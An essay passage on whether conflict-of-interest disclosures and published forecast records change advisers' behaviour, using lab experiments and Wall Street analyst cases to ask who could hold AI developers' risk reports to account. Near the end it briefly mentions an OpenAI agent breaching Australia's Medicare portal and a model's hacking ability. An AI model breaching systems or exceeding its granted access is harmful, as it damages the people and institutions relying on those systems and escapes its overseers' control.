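Even a complete and honest record changes a developer's conduct only if somebody reads and acts on it. Some rules for stock analysts required them to disclose conflicts of interest, such as banking fees from the company they were rating. These disclosures warn readers that a rating may be biased, but not by how much. Other rules required analysts to disclose their past forecasts, which readers can use to estimate the bias. If an analyst's last 50 target prices were on average 20 points too high, a reader can subtract 20 points from the next one. Most of the experiments on disclosure concern conflicts, and many of their results are discouraging.

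### Jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people make better decisions when they know about an adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The 147 participants were students, some acting as advisers and the rest as estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and read one adviser's suggestion.

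Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, disclosing how the adviser was paid. All advisers also recorded their own best guess, for a separate reward, so the experimenters could measure how much they exaggerated.

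| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration over adviser's own guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's absolute error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
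| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the suggestions. Estimators who read the warning set their estimates about $2.50 further from the suggestions, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Their errors grew, and their earnings fell by about a fifth, though the fall in earnings is only borderline statistically significant.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect readers to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel less obliged to be fair once they have given a warning. Estimators find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Telling them that the figure came from someone trying to mislead them made no significant difference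 to their answers.

People in the coin experiment tended to undervalue the jars, and the advisers' exaggeration cancelled this bias. With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 almost matched the average true value of $18.16, although individual guesses were further off. A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it. When estimators knew of the conflict, they discounted the advice significantly more but still earned over a third less.

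### When disclosing a conflict helped

Later studies support the finding about advisers more firmly than the one about readers. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the house-price experiment and marks it successful. Sunita Sah, who ran the repeat, again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but saw little or no sign that it made readers' guesses worse. When she pooled the two studies, she did find that readers lost money with disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) used a different set-up and found deceptive advice equally common with and without disclosure.

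Disclosure did help when readers could punish bad advice. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009), 101 advisers each guided an investor who was betting on a hidden number. Advisers knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so honest advice was 38, but they earned more if the investor guessed high. Some investors could commit to paying 10 points to have a bad adviser fined 25 if their bet failed. When the advisers' incentive was not disclosed, the average advice was 20 away from 38, whether or not investors could punish. Disclosure alone reduced the gap to 15, a change that was not statistically significant. Disclosure combined with the option to punish reduced it to 10, and investors' guesses became more accurate. Only 15% of investors in that group chose to punish, so the threat was enough to restrain most advisers.

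Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that such experiments make lying unrealistically easy to detect. An adviser who knew the range and said 70 was plainly lying, and was certain to be fined if the investor asked for it. A doctor or analyst with a conflict of interest usually believes their own advice, or can plausibly claim to. The objection applies strongly to AI risk reports that use phrases like "very unlikely", but less to numerical predictions with deadlines, which are easier to penalise.

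Professional norms may matter too. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could decrease or increase bias, depending on whether advisers thought their role was to put clients or themselves first.

The person who makes the disclosure can also affect what readers do. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 or a lottery worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% took it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. Many felt that by refusing they would be accusing him of bias or costing him money. In a related laboratory experiment, people followed bad advice 84% of the time if the adviser disclosed the conflict in person and 52% if a third party did. Somebody reading a system card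 alone feels little of this pressure, but an evaluator who works alongside a developer's staff may feel more.

### Whether readers respond to a record

People do give more weight to advisers they think are good. Researchers measure this by asking for an estimate before and after the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's when the adviser was described as poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser was described as good. If a reader thinks a failure has a 10% chance and a developer says 2%, these weights would bring the reader to 7.4%, 7.0% or 6.2% respectively. Readers would thus move further toward the estimate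 of a developer with a good reputation, but a mere description of the developer as poor would protect them less than one might hope.

Deck and Tracy come closer to testing a published record in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Advisers valued two jars of coins for a client, who then chose one to keep. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client picked them, and another 50 cents if the client chose jar A. After learning the value of their jar and the rough value of the other, clients rated the adviser from one to five stars. New clients saw the average rating, and an extra star raised an adviser's chance of being picked by about 32 percentage points.

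Advisers in this market did not favour jar A when clients didn't know about the bonus. When the experimenters disclosed the bonus, advisers valued a jar about 52 cents higher if it carried one. This suggests that a rating based on results can restrain advisers and that a warning about conflicts can weaken that restraint. But every group had ratings, so we can't tell how biased the advisers would have been without them. The advisers also earned more from being picked than from steering the client. An AI developer often has the opposite incentive, because delaying a profitable model costs it more than one wrong forecast.

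Readers outside the laboratory tend to use summaries. Deck and Tracy cite research showing that patients chose hospitals by rank rather than by the quality measures behind it. One study attributed fewer deaths to the publication of heart surgery results, while another found that doctors had protected their scores by choosing healthier patients. When American companies had to disclose payments to doctors, only 8% of participants in a study cited by Sah managed to find their own doctor on a public website listing the payments.

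### Large and small investors

Professional investors read analysts' ratings more sceptically than private investors do. *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) used New York Stock Exchange records to compare large trades, which usually come from institutions, with small ones, which usually come from individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted ratings further if the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares. Small traders took the ratings literally and did not discount them for this conflict, although they could have looked it up because underwriters' names are public.

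De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, estimated what this cost. They took 50 cases from the Global Settlement in which regulators alleged that analysts had misled the public about a company. For each group of investors, they calculated:

gain = Σ (shares bought − shares sold) × (final price − price that day)

If individuals bought 100 more shares than they sold on a day when the price was $20, and the stock ended the period at $12, they lost $800 on that day's trades. Altogether, individuals lost about $2.2 billion and institutions $845 million, although institutions did most of the trading. Investors betting that prices would fall also increased their positions in these companies, but not in similar ones.

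Besides being more sceptical, institutions had the advantage of speaking to analysts privately. The results were generally stronger where there was evidence that an analyst had tipped off selected clients. A printed warning about banking fees would not have given small investors the information those clients received. The public is in a similar position when a developer shows an outside reviewer the less reassuring evidence but removes it from the published report.

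These losses come from some of the worst cases, in which share prices were mostly falling, and trade size only roughly indicates who was trading. Some economists doubt that ordinary biased ratings hurt anyone much. If professionals know that analysts exaggerate, they will sell an overpraised stock until its price is fair, and a private investor who believes the rating then buys at a fair price. In a 2003 study cited by De Franco and colleagues, Iskoz concluded that individuals did not lose money by following analysts' advice.

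This argument is weakest for newly listed companies, where betting on a fall can be expensive. The stocks that underwriters' analysts recommended in 1990 and 1991 later did badly, so professionals had not fully corrected their prices. The gap between institutional and private investors also persisted after the reforms. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports that the study of "top picks", which covered 1999 to 2016, found that institutions, unlike private investors, could recognise the bad ones.

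AI users lack the partial protection that small investors get from market prices, which adjust when experts trade on their doubts. If an expert doubts a developer's safety claims, the model stays the same for everyone else unless the expert persuades the developer, its customers or a government to act.

### Who made analysts' records matter

Most private investors never studied an analyst's record, but several groups used information about analysts' records or conflicts of interest in ways that affected analysts. Fund managers voted in the *Institutional Investor* rankings, which influenced analysts' pay. According to De Franco and colleagues, hedge funds also voted, and they were among the analysts' most lucrative trading clients. Data vendors let researchers compare forecasts from many banks. Cain recounts that the television channels CNBC and CNNfn made analysts disclose their conflicts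 on air, and that a new rule stopped analysts from talking to newspapers that left such disclosures out.

New York's attorney general brought about more change than any other reader of analysts' ratings. The ratings had been available for years when he began investigating Merrill Lynch in 2001. Five investigators went through 30,000 e-mails about the firm's internet research, and state regulators reviewed more than 80,000 e-mails and other documents at Goldman Sachs. The ratings showed that analysts had been wrong, but it took the e-mails to show that some had not believed what they wrote. Getting the banks to settle required both kinds of evidence and the power to punish.

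### Who would do this for AI

| Possible reader | Reason to read closely | What it can do to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Legal duty | Fine it for false statements or broken rules |
| Large customers | Failures in their own work | Buy from a competitor |
| Insurers | They pay for accidents they cover | Charge more or refuse cover |
| Journalists | A story | Damage its reputation |
| Independent testers | It is their job | Publish a critical review |
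| Ordinary users | Usually little | Cancel a subscription |

Large customers most resemble institutional investors. They can test a model on their own work and reject it if it fails. But institutions that recognized a misleading rating protected themselves and had no reason to warn anyone else. A company that rejects an unreliable model may also keep its results private, and it has little reason to study risks that would fall mainly on other people.

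An insurer that covered those risks would have a direct reason to care about them. A policy might pay $1 billion if a model causes a disaster. The insurer should then expect to pay an average of $10 million a year if the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, and $1 million if it is 0.1%. It would therefore want to know which of the two a developer means by "very unlikely". But the insurer could instead exclude disasters from the policy, and then it would have no reason to ask.

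Journalists can reach ordinary users, who will rarely read a long risk report. But journalists can report only the incidents they know about, so a developer that discloses more incidents may look worse than one that hides them.

It is hard to find a public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a large customer, insurer or regulator rejected a model because of its system card. There may have been some, since such decisions are often private. Australia's government started planning new AI rules after an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal, but it was reacting to the breach, not to a published test.

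The clearer examples involve testers and developers. Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 in 2025 after Apollo's warning, and OpenAI restricted Astra in 2026 after early evidence of its hacking ability. In both cases the developer acted on a test result before the public could read about it. Outside readers have also had some effect. Criticism from researchers led Arena to label some scores provisional, and while preparing files for METR, Anthropic found a break-in it had missed.

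### Publication without a capable reader

A duty to publish can change conduct before anyone reads the result, if the discloser can remove whatever looks bad. Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes an experiment in which some advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Most accepted the conflicted arrangement, which paid more, when it would stay secret, but far fewer did when they would have to disclose it. An AI developer that had to publish its testers' launch bonuses might likewise stop paying them. It would still have an interest in selling the model, though, and it might avoid an embarrassing test result by not running the test.

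Publishing judgments of risk probably works only if at least one reader can both find a mistake and penalize it. That reader need not impose penalties often, since most investors in Church and Kuang's study never chose to punish anyone. METR has the skill to find mistakes but cannot fine anyone. Regulators in California and Europe can impose fines, but not simply because a sincere forecast turns out wrong.

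A law could name a body to score every developer's predictions and require the regulator to answer the body's findings in public by a set date. Repeated failures could lead to closer inspection or a longer outside test before the next release, which would put pressure on a developer without fining it for an honest mistake. Nobody had a comparable duty to score the banks' quarterly files. If AI evaluation histories are published on the same terms, developers will probably word their reports more carefully but make the same release decisions.
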